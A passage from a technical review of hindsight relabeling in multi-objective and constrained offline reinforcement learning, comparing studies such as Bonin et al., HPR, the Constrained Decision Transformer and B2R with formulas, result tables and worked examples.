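Bonin and colleagues found a fault in the standard way of computing the achieved label. Some tasks express energy use as a negative reward, but a preference can't have negative weights, so the standard formula sets negative entries to zero before it divides by the sum:

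$$\omega'_i = \frac{\max(o_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(o_j, 0)},$$

where $o$ is the achieved reward vector. Suppose one step earns 3 for speed and −1 for energy. The formula turns (3, −1) into (3, 0) and then into the label (1, 0). A gentler step that earned (3, −0.1) would get the same label. The energy objective can never receive any weight from this formula, because its reward is never positive.

In the four robot tasks in the study that have such a cost, between 86 and 100 percent of the new labels put all the weight on one objective or split it equally, regardless of the robot's behavior.

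The repair first rescales each objective so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then divides by the sum. If speed rewards range from 0 to 4 and energy rewards from −2 to 0, the step that earned (3, −1) becomes (0.75, 0.5), which gives the label (0.6, 0.4).

Bonin and colleagues measured the effect of relabeling with *Cohen's d*, the change in average expected utility divided by the standard deviation across seeds. A value of −2 means utility fell by two standard deviations. The table shows the effect on CAPQL with both formulas.

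| Task | Informative labels, standard formula | Effect, standard formula | Effect, repaired formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Ant (two objectives) | 14% | −1.41 | +0.04 |
| MO-Swimmer | 0% | −1.50 | −0.48 |
| MO-HalfCheetah | 0% | −1.80 | −0.63 |
| MO-Walker2d | 5% | −12.0 | −2.16 |
| MO-Hopper (two objectives) | over 92% | −2.01 | −3.48 |

(Unusually small variation between seeds accounts for much of the size of the −12.0.) The repair removed the harm on MO-Ant and most of it on MO-Swimmer and MO-HalfCheetah. It didn't help on MO-Hopper, which has no energy cost in this version, so the fault can't fully explain the harm. Bonin and colleagues used the repaired formula for their main results.

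HPR's softplus has nearly the same fault, though Shianifar and colleagues don't discuss it. A return of −5 becomes 0.007, and anything lower is practically zero. If a humanoid run earns 300 for speed and −50 for energy, its return-aligned label is effectively (1, 0). Four of the six HPR tasks have a control cost, including MO-Humanoid, where HPR gained most, and MO-HalfCheetah, where it lost most. The cosine filter makes this worse. At a threshold of 0.7, it would reject even an equal weighting for that run, because the cosine between the weighting and the returns is 0.58.

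### Harm in 19 of 36 settings

In the main experiment, Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine tasks, for a total of 36 settings. The algorithms were CAPQL, GPI-PD, another established method, and two hybrids that helped separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of how the algorithm draws preferences. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 15 to 32 seeds per setting, and only the replay buffer differed between conditions.

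Relabeling worsened results in 19 settings, made no statistically significant difference in 16 and improved results in one. The effects ranged from −4.03, for GPI-PD on MO-HalfCheetah, to +1.03, for GPI-PD on the three-objective MO-Ant, where expected utility rose from 108 to 124. Relabeling worsened results on the three-objective MO-Hopper with all four algorithms and did not affect results on MO-Humanoid with any of them. On most other tasks, the effect depended on the algorithm.

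Relabeling harms these agents, even though each relabeled example is still valid for a critic, because the agents learn only about the preferences stored in the buffer. If an untrained hopper always falls forward within a few dozen steps, all its episodes get similar labels, and the critic is no longer trained on most of the preferences that users might request. Bonin and colleagues call this *preference coverage collapse*.

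They first looked for other explanations:

- **Noisy labels.** The default label comes from the reward at a single step, which may say little about the run. Using the return-to-go instead recovered only 7 percent of the loss on the two-objective MO-Hopper. The critic's prediction errors were also smaller with relabeled preferences than with the original ones in 34 of the 36 settings, so it had no trouble fitting the new labels.
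- **Prioritization.** Some buffers replay surprising transitions more often. On its own this had little effect, and in combination with relabeling it made things clearly worse on one task and clearly better on another.
- **Buffer structure.** Changing how the buffer stores, groups and discards transitions caused no detectable harm in 256 runs. Nine of the 16 comparisons were too imprecise to establish that there was no effect, but a loss the size of relabeling's largest ones would have been visible.

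In one of the buffer tests, replacing preferences with random ones did no detectable harm on either task tried (−0.15 and +0.12). This suggests that how narrow the new labels are matters more than whether they differ from the request.

Short failed episodes account for part of the damage. When Bonin and colleagues turned off the rule that ends an episode after a fall, the effect on the two-objective MO-Hopper shrank from −2.86 to −0.51. Not relabeling episodes shorter than 200 steps recovered 61 percent of the loss. But GPI-PD's two largest losses were on MO-Swimmer and MO-HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early.

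### Measuring coverage

The collapse needs a measure, and Bonin and colleagues propose two. The first, *effective coverage*, counts how many different trade-offs a policy offers. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of preferences for which outcome $k$ is the best one in the policy's set of outcomes $F$. Then

$$C(F) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big).$$

If two outcomes are each best for half of the preferences, $C$ is 2. If one of them is best for 90 percent, $C$ falls to 1.38. A policy that produces the same outcome for every preference has a $C$ of 1.

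The second measure, *abandoned preference mass* (APM), is the share of preferences for which the user is clearly worse off than with the original algorithm:

$$\text{APM}(F; F_0) = \frac{\big|\{\omega \in W : U_F(\omega) < 0.9\, U_{F_0}(\omega)\}\big|}{|W|},$$

where $W$ is the set of test preferences, $U_F(\omega)$ is the highest weighted return available in $F$, and $F_0$ is the set of outcomes without relabeling.

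The two can differ. For example, suppose the original policy can produce the outcomes (100, 20) and (20, 100), and all preferences are equally likely.

| Outcomes after relabeling | Effective coverage | Abandoned preference mass |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 20) | 1 | 46% |
| (50, 10) and (10, 50) | 2 | 100% |
| (110, 110) | 1 | 0% |

In the second row the policy still offers two trade-offs, both of them bad. In the third it offers one outcome that suits everybody.

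Effective coverage fell in 22 of the 32 settings with usable data, from an average of 2.6 trade-offs to 1.9. Even the original algorithms offered few distinct trade-offs. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that, even without relabeling, a network often learns a few similar behaviors and uses them for a wide range of preferences.

In the harmed settings, relabeling abandoned 69 percent of preferences on average. APM tracked the harm closely, with a rank correlation of −0.73, compared with +0.40 for effective coverage. This correlation isn't independent evidence of a cause, because APM itself measures lost utility, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge.

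They also varied the share of relabeled transitions, which is a better test of the cause. On the two-objective MO-Hopper with CAPQL, the results were:

| Share of transitions relabeled | Effect on expected utility |
|---|---|
| 25% | +0.15 |
| 50% | +0.02 |
| 75% | −0.49 |
| 100% | −3.48 |

Up to half of the labels could change without harm, and most of the damage came with the last quarter. Even a minority of original labels apparently keeps the critic trained across the range. (Bonin and colleagues first describe relabeled copies as stored beside the originals. But then "100 percent" would leave half the labels unchanged, so in this experiment the new label must have replaced the old one.)

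The same setting also fits the theory less well than the name "collapse" suggests. Its APM was 100 percent, and its outcomes stayed diverse while getting worse under every preference. An agent that had merely specialized in the corner it kept visiting should still have performed well there. Bonin and colleagues did find this pattern in three of the four strongly harmed settings they examined by preference, where utility held up near the achieved trade-off and fell elsewhere.

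### Mixing the two preferences

Their repair keeps part of the original request in every label:

$$\omega_{\text{used}} = (1 - \lambda)\,\omega_{\text{requested}} + \lambda\,\omega_{\text{achieved}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.25.$$

If the agent was asked for (0.2, 0.8) and achieved (1, 0), the new label is (0.4, 0.6). Even if every episode achieves (1, 0), requests with first weights from 0 to 1 produce labels with first weights from 0.25 to 1. The critic still trains on three quarters of the range, but no longer on the quarter that gives the second objective the most weight.

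With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.25 in every setting, mixing brought 16 of the 19 harmed settings back to roughly the level of no relabeling and cut the average APM in the harmed settings from 69 to 6 percent. The other three were only mildly harmed, and their recovery was hard to measure. The most harmed setting, GPI-PD on MO-HalfCheetah, improved from −4.03 to −0.51. Of the 16 settings that relabeling had left unchanged, only GPI-PD on a mountain-car task got significantly worse (−0.66).

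For most of the harmed settings, though, a designer could get the same result by not relabeling at all. The clearest evidence for mixing comes from GPI-PD on the three-objective MO-Ant, where the benefit grew from +1.03 with full relabeling to +2.42 with mixing, and to +4.46 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Mixing beat both the original labels and the fully achieved ones, so it must do more than dilute the relabeling.

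For comparison, Bonin and colleagues rejected the relabels with the largest prediction errors and fully replaced the other labels. This recovered only 62 percent of the loss for GPI-PD on MO-HalfCheetah and MO-Swimmer. The filter accepted 75 to 88 percent of relabels, so 12 to 25 percent of the original labels remained. Given the MO-Hopper result at 75 percent, keeping some original labels might explain the partial recovery, even if choosing them by prediction error made no difference.

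Bonin and colleagues limit their claims to robot tasks with two or three objectives and to the four algorithms they tested. They haven't tried discrete actions, more objectives or methods that train several policies. They also don't rule out that the repaired formula misrepresents the achieved trade-off in some other way. They recommend testing any label that replaces a requested outcome with an achieved one before trusting it.

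### Can both studies be right?

The studies use the same algorithm, CAPQL, and share six tasks, so their results can be compared. The HPR column below is calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Shianifar and colleagues report. It is only a rough guide because there were only five seeds.

| Task | Effect of HPR on expected utility | Effect of achieved labels alone |
|---|---|---|
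| MO-Hopper (two objectives) | +1.24 | −3.48 |
| MO-Walker2d | +1.09 | −2.16 |
| MO-HalfCheetah | −0.05 | −0.63 |
| MO-Humanoid | +3.79 | +0.12 |
| MO-Ant (two objectives) | +1.36 | +0.04 |
| MO-Swimmer | −0.06 | −0.48 |

HPR did better on all six tasks, and on two of them the studies' results conflict. The most likely reason is that the agents trained on different numbers of achieved labels. HPR keeps the original copy of every transition, and these originals make up 30 to 70 percent of its batches. Many of the relabeled copies come from the Dirichlet distribution, which stays near the original preference and so preserves the range. With four Dirichlet copies per transition and no filtering, return-aligned copies make up one sixth of the buffer. Bonin and colleagues found no harm on MO-Hopper until more than half of the labels were achieved labels.

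This is an inference, since neither study tested it, and it explains only why HPR did no harm, not why it improved results. Relabeling 25 or 50 percent of transitions left MO-Hopper results about the same, and achieved labels had no effect on MO-Humanoid at any point. The improvement may come from the Dirichlet copies. If so, HPR's success is due more to nearby random preferences than to the achieved trade-off. Running HPR with only the Dirichlet copies, and then with only the return-aligned ones, would show which copies produce the gains.

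The experiments differ in other ways too. Shianifar and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, computed labels from whole episodes instead of single steps, used softplus, and had filters available. Training time may matter least, because relabeling remained harmless when Bonin and colleagues extended two tasks to 400,000 steps. The baselines are also hard to compare. Plain CAPQL's expected utility on the two-objective MO-Hopper is 2,371 in one study and 178 in the other, perhaps because of discounting. Shianifar and colleagues call for more seeds, more objectives and learned rules for accepting labels.

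### The same label on fixed data

Lin and colleagues' strictest filter is the closest test of the label on a fixed dataset, since it amounts to replacing all the labels with achieved trade-offs. Replacing all of them was the worst case on a growing buffer, but on D4MORL it usually beat random preferences, even for the method with a pessimistic critic and no explicit imitation penalty. With that method on the expert data, achieved labels gave a higher hypervolume than random preferences on four of five datasets, by a large margin on MO-Walker2d (4.54 million against 2.55 million) and MO-Swimmer (32,100 against 22,600). The exception was MO-Hopper, where achieved labels gave a lower hypervolume (14.5 million against 17.1 million).

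Here, the random labels made outcomes bunch together. Lin and colleagues report *sparsity*, the average squared distance between neighboring outcomes on the front. For the pessimistic critic on expert MO-Walker2d, sparsity was about 135,000 with achieved labels and close to zero with random ones. This suggests that changing the preference hardly changed the outcome when the labels were random. The critic's penalty probably contributes, because it raises the estimated value of the recorded action under whatever preference the action is labeled with. It therefore treats that action as a good example, much as imitation does.

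Full replacement may have worked because the D4MORL data has three advantages that an untrained agent's buffer lacks. Each of D4MORL's policies was tuned to one trade-off, so the achieved ratio is a decent estimate of the intended preference. Lin and colleagues also used the versions with evenly spread preferences, so the labels cover the range. Finally, D4MORL defines its energy reward so that it is normally positive, which avoids the clipping fault.

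A fixed dataset collected under a single preference should be riskier, because its achieved labels would crowd together as they do in the growing buffers. Lin and colleagues have nine such datasets, made from older robot recordings, but they trained their own methods on them only with random preferences. They gave achieved labels to two imitation methods that need a preference for every trajectory. A plain imitator fell short of the hypervolume of the recorded trajectories on eight of the nine datasets, and an imitator that also takes target returns fell short on four. The diffusion policy with random preferences exceeded that hypervolume on all nine. Lin and colleagues attribute the imitators' results to inaccurate labels, but the diffusion policy also had a critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A direct test would train the same critic on one of these datasets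 twice, once with each kind of label.

Someone with a fixed dataset can compute and plot the achieved labels before training. If the labels cluster in one part of the range, full replacement is risky. The mixing repair may not be available, because it needs the preference requested when each trajectory was recorded. D4MORL stores that preference, but the older robot recordings have none because their policies pursued a single objective.

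## Assigning impossible reward and cost targets to the best safe trajectory

Hindsight labels cover only the outcomes that some trajectory achieved, but users also ask for outcomes that none did. In the Constrained Decision Transformer, Liu and colleagues make up reward and cost targets that the data can't satisfy and attach each pair to the highest-reward trajectory that keeps within the requested cost. The policy then learns to imitate that trajectory when a user asks for more reward than any trajectory earned within that cost.

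### Three frontiers

The method relies on three functions of a cost $\kappa$, all computed from the dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PF}(\kappa) &= \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} R(\tau) \;\text{ with }\; C(\tau) \leq \kappa, \\
\mathrm{RF}(\kappa) &= \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} R(\tau) \;\text{ with }\; C(\tau) = \kappa, \\
\mathrm{IPF}(\kappa) &= \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} R(\tau) \;\text{ with }\; C(\tau) \geq \kappa.
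\end{aligned}$$

The first is the dataset's Pareto frontier. The *reward frontier* RF gives the best reward return at exactly a given cost, so it is defined only at costs that some trajectory had. The *inverse Pareto frontier* IPF gives the best reward return at that cost or above. For example, an invented dataset has three trajectories, with (reward, cost) returns of (30, 2), (55, 5) and (90, 12).

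| Cost $\kappa$ | PF | RF | IPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 5 | 55 | 55 | 90 |
| 6 | 55 | undefined | 90 |
| 12 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

PF minus IPF shows how much reward can be gained in the data by breaking a limit. At a limit of 6 it is 55 − 90 = −35, so a policy that pursues only reward will tend to copy the run that breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within a single task, a lower difference makes the problem harder. To test this, they took two robot datasets and deleted the over-limit trajectories that had earned more than those at the limit. They then trained an ordinary Decision Transformer, which has no cost input, on the full and the reduced data. With the reduced data, its average cost fell from 3.58 to 0.97 times the limit, while its average reward stayed at about 72.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

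Deleting high-cost trajectories therefore works fairly well for a single cost limit. But a user who later accepts a looser limit needs a new policy, trained on different data. Relabeling keeps those trajectories and teaches the policy when to use them.

### From a made-up request to a training example

The augmentation repeats these steps as many times as the programmer chooses:

1. Draw a cost target $\kappa$ uniformly between the lowest and highest cost in the dataset.
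2. Draw a reward target $\rho$ uniformly between $\mathrm{RF}(\kappa)$ and a maximum that the programmer sets.
3. Find $\tau^*$, the trajectory with the highest return among those whose cost is at most $\kappa$.
4. Copy $\tau^*$. Add $\rho - R(\tau^*)$ to its return-to-go at every step and $\kappa - C(\tau^*)$ to its cost-to-go. Leave the states and actions alone.
5. Add the copy to the training data.

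Suppose the draw is a reward of 80 and a cost of 6. The run that earned 90 has a cost above 6, so the target goes to (55, 5), the higher-earning of the other two. Its reward labels rise by 25 and its cost labels by 1. If the run has three stretches, with rewards of 20, 25 and 10 and costs of 2, 2 and 1, the labels change as follows.

| Point in the run | Original (return-to-go, cost-to-go) | Relabeled |
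|---|---|---|
| Start | (55, 5) | (80, 6) |
| After the first stretch | (35, 3) | (60, 4) |
| After the second stretch | (10, 1) | (35, 2) |
| End | (0, 0) | (25, 1) |

The relabeled column is also exactly what the network sees at deployment if a user requests (80, 6) and the robot repeats this run. The robot earns 20 at a cost of 2, the targets drop to (60, 4), and so on. The match holds for any trajectory, because the return-to-go at step $t$ is the whole return minus what came before:

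$$R_t + \rho - R(\tau^*) = \rho - (r_1 + \dots + r_{t-1}).$$

Shifting the labels by a constant keeps them consistent with the return-to-go at deployment. If the programmer multiplied them by 80/55 instead, the return-to-go after the first stretch would be 51 in training but 60 at deployment, so the network would soon receive inputs that were not in the relabeled run.

The countdown ends with 25 of the requested reward and 1 of the permitted cost remaining. It gives the user no sign that the request was impossible to meet.

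### Cost first, then reward

The new label is wrong as a prediction, because at the start of the last stretch it gives the remaining reward as 35 when only 10 follows. But an imitating policy only needs the label to indicate which recorded behavior to copy, and these labels do that well, unlike the random labels that a policy learns to ignore.

In the example, a policy that learns the rule perfectly responds to requests as follows.

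| Requested (reward, cost) | Achieved |
|---|---|
| (80, 6) | (55, 5) |
| (95, 6) | (55, 5) |
| (95, 3) | (30, 2) |
| (95, 12) | (90, 12) |

The cost target has priority, and the policy gets as much of the requested reward as the recorded trajectories allow. When the reward target is set high, as it often is in practice, only the cost target affects the policy. Changing it moves the policy along the recorded frontier, so reward and cost change together, while raising the reward target from 80 to 95 has no effect. The method handles conflicting targets sensibly, but it doesn't produce combinations of reward and cost that the dataset lacked.

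The programmer, not the data, determines which target takes priority. The choice is easy with a cost limit, because the limit must hold and extra reward is only desirable. If the two targets were rewards for speed and saving energy, someone would have to decide which one to prioritize.

The relabeling doesn't make the targets independent either. Reward and cost have a correlation of 0.99 in the three original trajectories. If the programmer caps the reward target at 100 and uses PF wherever RF is undefined, the labels on the copies have a correlation of about 0.27. The correlation stays positive because the frontier rises with cost, which raises the average reward target above the frontier.

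Liu and colleagues call any pair above the reward frontier "infeasible", but this means only that no recorded trajectory achieved it. In the earlier doorway example, the first half of run A followed by the second half of run B would give (80, 2), but the augmentation attaches a request for (80, 6) to run B, which earned only 50. Each relabeled copy of run B therefore further trains the policy to repeat B's slow first half, although a better route was in the data.

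The search in step 3 also ignores where a trajectory started. If the best safe trajectory began next to its destination, its copies don't show what to do from the far side of the building. From there, the network has to generalize from other trajectories and may not follow the rule of priority.

### Costs that no trajectory has

Step 1 of the published pseudocode draws a cost from a continuous range, but step 2 needs $\mathrm{RF}(\kappa)$, which exists only at recorded costs. In all five tasks that Liu and colleagues use, each time step has a cost of 0 or 1, so every recorded cost is a whole number and a continuous draw almost never matches one. The paper doesn't specify what to do then, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose.

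The choice affects what the policy learns. For a cost target of 11 in the example, the Pareto frontier gives a reward of 55, the nearest recorded cost (12) gives 90, and a straight line between (55, 5) and (90, 12) gives 85. With the first option, the program can assign the target (70, 11) to copies of the safe run that earned 55. With the other two it can't, because 70 counts as below the frontier. The network must then generalize from nearby recorded trajectories, one of which has a cost of 12, above the target.

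Even at recorded costs, the reward frontier can dip because a dataset has few trajectories at each cost. Liu and colleagues see such dips in their plots. If the example had a fourth trajectory, (40, 8), a draw of (45, 8) would lie above the reward frontier, but the best trajectory within that cost would still be (55, 5). The reward shift would be −10, and the countdown would end at −10. This is harmless when more reward is always better, but a user who wants exactly 45 would get 55.

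### The 2023 ablation

Liu and colleagues tested the augmentation by removing it. They trained each version with three random seeds on five simulated robot tasks and ran 20 test episodes per seed. The cost limit was 10. The table again shows costs divided by the limit and rewards scaled so that 100 is the best return in the dataset.

| Task | Reward, full method | Cost, full method | Reward, no relabeling | Cost, no relabeling | Cost, relabeling without randomness |
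|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 89.76 | 0.83 | 93.62 | 1.53 | 1.42 |
| Car-Circle | 89.53 | 0.85 | 89.80 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Car-Run | 99.00 | 0.45 | 99.58 | 1.89 | 17.53 |
| Drone-Circle | 73.01 | 0.88 | 74.90 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Drone-Run | 63.64 | 0.58 | 66.93 | 1.53 | 1.36 |
| Average | 82.99 | 0.72 | 84.97 | 1.54 | 4.55 |

Without relabeling, the policy exceeded the cost limit on every task. Relabeling cut the average cost by about half, while reward fell by only 2 points. Car-Run had the largest violation without relabeling, even though its frontier is almost flat and exceeding the limit there earns hardly any extra reward. The policy probably violated the limit because it responded badly to targets that the data didn't cover.

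The last column shows that relabeling isn't enough by itself. The full method predicts a probability distribution over actions and samples from it, whereas the original Decision Transformer outputs a single action. When Liu and colleagues kept the relabeling but went back to single actions, the average cost rose to 4.55, no better than the 4.42 of their baseline with neither technique, although Car-Run dominates both averages. On the other four tasks, the average was 2.57 without relabeling and 1.30 with it, which is much lower but still over the limit.

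They offer a conjecture about why randomness helps. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, and only the first two appear in the data. A network may extrapolate that the third action is both the best and safe. A deterministic policy then takes it every time, at an average cost of 10, while a policy that chooses in proportion to reward takes it half the time, at an average cost of 5. Randomness lowers the cost in this example only because the deterministic policy makes that mistake. If it had correctly chosen the second action, randomness would have raised the average cost from 0 to 5.

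The relabeled copies also explain why, in the earlier experiment, raising only the reward target led to violations of the cost limit without relabeling but not with it. The copies pair very large reward targets with the behavior of trajectories that stayed within the cost target. Without the copies, larger reward targets were mostly paired with higher-cost behavior.

A simpler method is to discard the over-limit trajectories and imitate the rest. This also stayed within the limit on all five tasks, with an average cost of 0.39, but its reward was only 71.04. Liu and colleagues conclude from the 12-point gap that their method does more than copy data. The comparison doesn't establish that, because their method learns from the best safe trajectories, while the simpler one imitates good and bad ones alike. They also tried imitating only trajectories near the Pareto frontier, which gave a reward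 of 88.91 at a cost of 2.24, but some of those trajectories were far above the limit. The closest match to their method would have been to imitate only trajectories that were both near the frontier and within the limit, which they didn't test.

### When the best safe trajectory was lucky

This relabeling assumes, as Liu and colleagues state, that some policy can reliably reproduce any trajectory in the dataset. The assumption fails for trajectories that did well by luck.

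The augmentation amplifies the harm from lucky trajectories. Suppose the example dataset also contains a reckless run that happened to avoid every obstacle and finished with a reward of 85 and a cost of 3. It would be the best trajectory for every cost target from 3 to 12. Those targets make up 90 percent of the range, so about 90 percent of the copies would teach the policy to drive recklessly.

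The published implementation has two safeguards:

- **Sampling near the frontier.** Instead of always copying the frontier trajectory, the program draws one from its neighborhood on a plot of reward against cost. A trajectory's chance falls with its distance from the frontier point. Some copies still go to the lucky run, but others go to ordinary ones.
- **A density filter.** The program divides the plot into a grid, counts the trajectories in each cell and discards those in nearly empty cells before training.

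As a test, Liu and colleagues relabeled a small share of the high-cost trajectories in the Drone-Run data with false cost returns below the limit. On the unaltered data, the method had achieved a reward of 63.64 at a cost of 0.58.

| Doctored share | Reward, sampling | Cost, sampling | Reward, density filter | Cost, density filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63.50 | 0.78 | 62.37 | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 63.11 | 0.43 | 62.67 | 0.72 |
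| 1.0% | 68.13 | 0.31 | 60.85 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 62.63 | 0.68 | 67.55 | 0.75 |
| 2.0% | 58.80 | 0.86 | 64.31 | 1.32 |

Nine of the ten results are within the limit. But the appendix has no run on the doctored data without a safeguard, so it's unclear how much the safeguards contributed. The costs also rise and fall irregularly as the doctored share grows, which suggests that much of the variation is noise between seeds.

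Trajectories that succeeded through real luck would probably be harder to detect. In the earlier example of a risky action, the lucky outcome made up 5 percent of all recordings, far too many for a density filter to treat as outliers. The filter can also remove the skillful trajectories that the dataset most needs, because a rare trajectory with high reward and low cost looks the same on the plot whether it was lucky or skillful. Liu and colleagues observe that their filter removed some normal trajectories too.

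They suggest two further remedies without testing them. One is to learn how the environment usually responds to each action and discard the least probable trajectories, which at least tests for luck directly. The other is to count how many made-up requests each frontier trajectory receives and reject any that receives a very large share, such as 80 out of 100. That rule could reject a trajectory that wasn't lucky. In the clean three-trajectory example, (55, 5) receives about 70 percent of the requests only because no trajectory has a cost between 5 and 12. They also warn that the augmentation may still fail on extremely noisy data.

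### Adding critics to the same rule

In September 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reused this augmentation unchanged and added two critics to the policy. One estimates future reward, $Q^r$, and the other future cost, $Q^c$. The policy $\pi$ minimizes

$$\lVert a - \pi \rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha_1\, Q^r(s, \pi) \;+\; \alpha_2\, Q^c(s, \pi),$$

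where $a$ is the recorded action and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the influence of the critics. The first term still pulls the policy toward the best safe trajectory when a request is impossible. The other two can pull it toward something better. The critics learn from the recorded rewards and costs and don't take the targets as inputs, so the false labels reach them only indirectly, through the policy's choice of later actions.

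The system also uses the critics to choose targets at deployment. At each step, it takes 50 pairs of targets with the same cost target and randomly varied reward targets, and the transformer proposes an action for each pair. The system discards actions whose predicted future cost is above the remaining cost target and, of the rest, takes the one with the highest predicted reward. In effect, it searches for a reward target that suits the cost limit, much as Wachi and colleagues' method does, but it uses the critics' estimates instead of real trial episodes.

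Errors in the cost critic's estimates can let unsafe actions pass the check. The critic also discounts later costs, while the cost target is an undiscounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady cost of 0.1 per step over 200 steps adds up to 20, but its discounted value is only 8.7, which would satisfy a limit of 10. If every action fails the check, the selection formula has no solution.

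Hu and colleagues tested the components on two tasks, driving on difficult roads in dense traffic and controlling a one-legged robot with a speed limit. They chose these tasks because high rewards were hard to get and their method had improved a lot on its rivals there, so the gains are probably larger than usual. Rewards are on a scale of about 0 to 1, and costs are again relative to the limit.

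| Relabeling | Critics in training | Choice among targets | Driving (reward, cost) | Hopper (reward, cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.04, 1.49 |
| yes | no | no | 0.40, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.50, 0.93 | 0.66, 0.56 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.50, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.45 |

Without critics, relabeling raised the hopper's reward from almost nothing to 0.54 and brought its cost below the limit. Relabeling had slightly reduced reward in the 2023 experiments, so caution alone does not explain the improvement here. Without relabeling, the unfamiliar request may have disrupted the hopper's movement altogether.

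With critics, the policy stayed within the limit on both tasks even without relabeling. Adding the relabeled copies still improved the hopper's reward from 0.66 to 0.88 and lowered the cost on both tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower cost to "stitching" extra safe trajectories into the data, but the augmentation copies whole trajectories without joining them, so any joining would have to come from the critics.

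Choosing among candidate targets helped more on the hopper task than on the driving task. Hu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 1 to 100 on the driving task. The reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 and the cost between 0.80 and 0.90, with no clear trend. The differences in reward are about as large as the variation between seeds, so searching over candidates adds little on this task.

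Their theorem doesn't explain how the method would reach a missing combination. It assumes only that the dataset covers the reward target and the cost target separately, and it bounds the two errors separately. A dataset of slow, safe runs and fast, dangerous ones meets this assumption for a target that is both fast and safe, even though there may be no policy that can achieve it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the best reward and the lowest cost may not be achievable together. The theorem also assumes that the critics make high-reward and low-cost actions more likely, which is the benefit it is supposed to explain.

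The method stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 38 tasks of the DSRL benchmark, while the Constrained Decision Transformer often exceeded it. But Hu and colleagues picked each method's configuration by its measured reward and cost, which requires test episodes in the environment. On some tasks, staying safe also meant earning less reward. On the two CarButton tasks, where a car must press buttons while avoiding hazards, the scaled rewards were −0.15 and −0.33, which means the returns were lower than the worst return used to set the scale.

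The user can now set only the cost limit, because the system varies the reward target and keeps whichever action the critics rate highest. Hu and colleagues show that raising this limit generally improves the reward, but they also adjusted the reward target for each limit, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cost target.

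## Treating the cost label as a budget

When the Constrained Decision Transformer's augmentation attaches a target reward of 80 and a target cost of 6 to a run with a reward of 55 and a cost of 5, the reward label is false. The cost label is also false if it means that the run cost exactly 6, but it is true if it means that the run cost at most 6. Under that second reading, any cost label of 5 or more is true for this run.

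### Exact and budget readings

On the *exact reading*, a cost label $b$ is true of a trajectory $\tau$ only if $C(\tau) = b$. On the *budget reading*, it is true whenever $C(\tau) \leq b$, so a program can raise cost labels without making them false. A reward label $\rho$ can similarly be read as "at least this much", which is true whenever $R(\tau) \geq \rho$, so a program may lower reward labels but not raise them.

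Treating the cost label as an upper limit lets more trajectories match a request. In the invented dataset of 100 trajectories, none had a reward of 80 and a cost of exactly 5, but five had a reward of 80 and a cost of at most 5. For a user with a limit of 5, coverage is therefore 0.05 instead of zero.

It doesn't help with the combination users most want, high reward at low cost, because truthful relabeling can only lower the reward label or raise the cost label. In the dataset with 50 slow runs at (20, 2) and 50 fast ones at (80, 8), the slow runs can truthfully carry the label (20, 8). Neither kind can carry (80, 2), because the slow runs earned too little reward and the fast ones had too high a cost.

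A true label can still reflect luck. A recording of a risky action that happened to cost nothing can truthfully carry any limit.

### Starting every safe trajectory at the limit

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat the cost label as a budget for every trajectory within a limit. They argue that otherwise a policy with a cost target of $\kappa$ learns mainly from trajectories that cost close to $\kappa$, and there may be few of these. In their example, a car earns reward for speed and incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on runs at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and breaking the limit, while one also trained on slower runs stayed below it.

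Their method, B2R, has three steps:

1. Discard every trajectory that cost more than $\kappa$.
2. Add $\kappa - C(\tau)$ to the cost-to-go at every step of the others, so that each starts at $\kappa$. Leave the returns-to-go, states and actions alone.
3. Train a transformer to imitate the result, and start its cost target at $\kappa$ when it is deployed.

Suppose the limit is 4 and a six-step run has costs of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The total cost is 2, which is 2 below the limit, so B2R adds 2 to each label. Su and colleagues also tried three other ways of making the labels start at the limit, and the table shows all four.

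| Cost-to-go labels | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Random | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scale | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

"Average" spreads the unspent budget of 2 evenly over the six steps. "Random" adds a cost of 1 to randomly chosen zero-cost steps, here the third and the sixth. "Scale" doubles every label, which cannot work for a run with zero cost.

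If we treat the cost label as a budget, all four sets of labels are true, because no label is below the remaining cost. But only the shifted labels decrease the way the budget does at deployment.

On nine tasks, Su and colleagues found that all four methods beat the original labels and that shifting gave the best balance of reward and cost. Scaling sometimes earned more reward but broke the limit more often, especially where costs were rare. Averaging did worse on tasks where the timing of costs mattered. Random labels did surprisingly well, so matching the countdown exactly may matter less than expected.

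### How the shifted labels work

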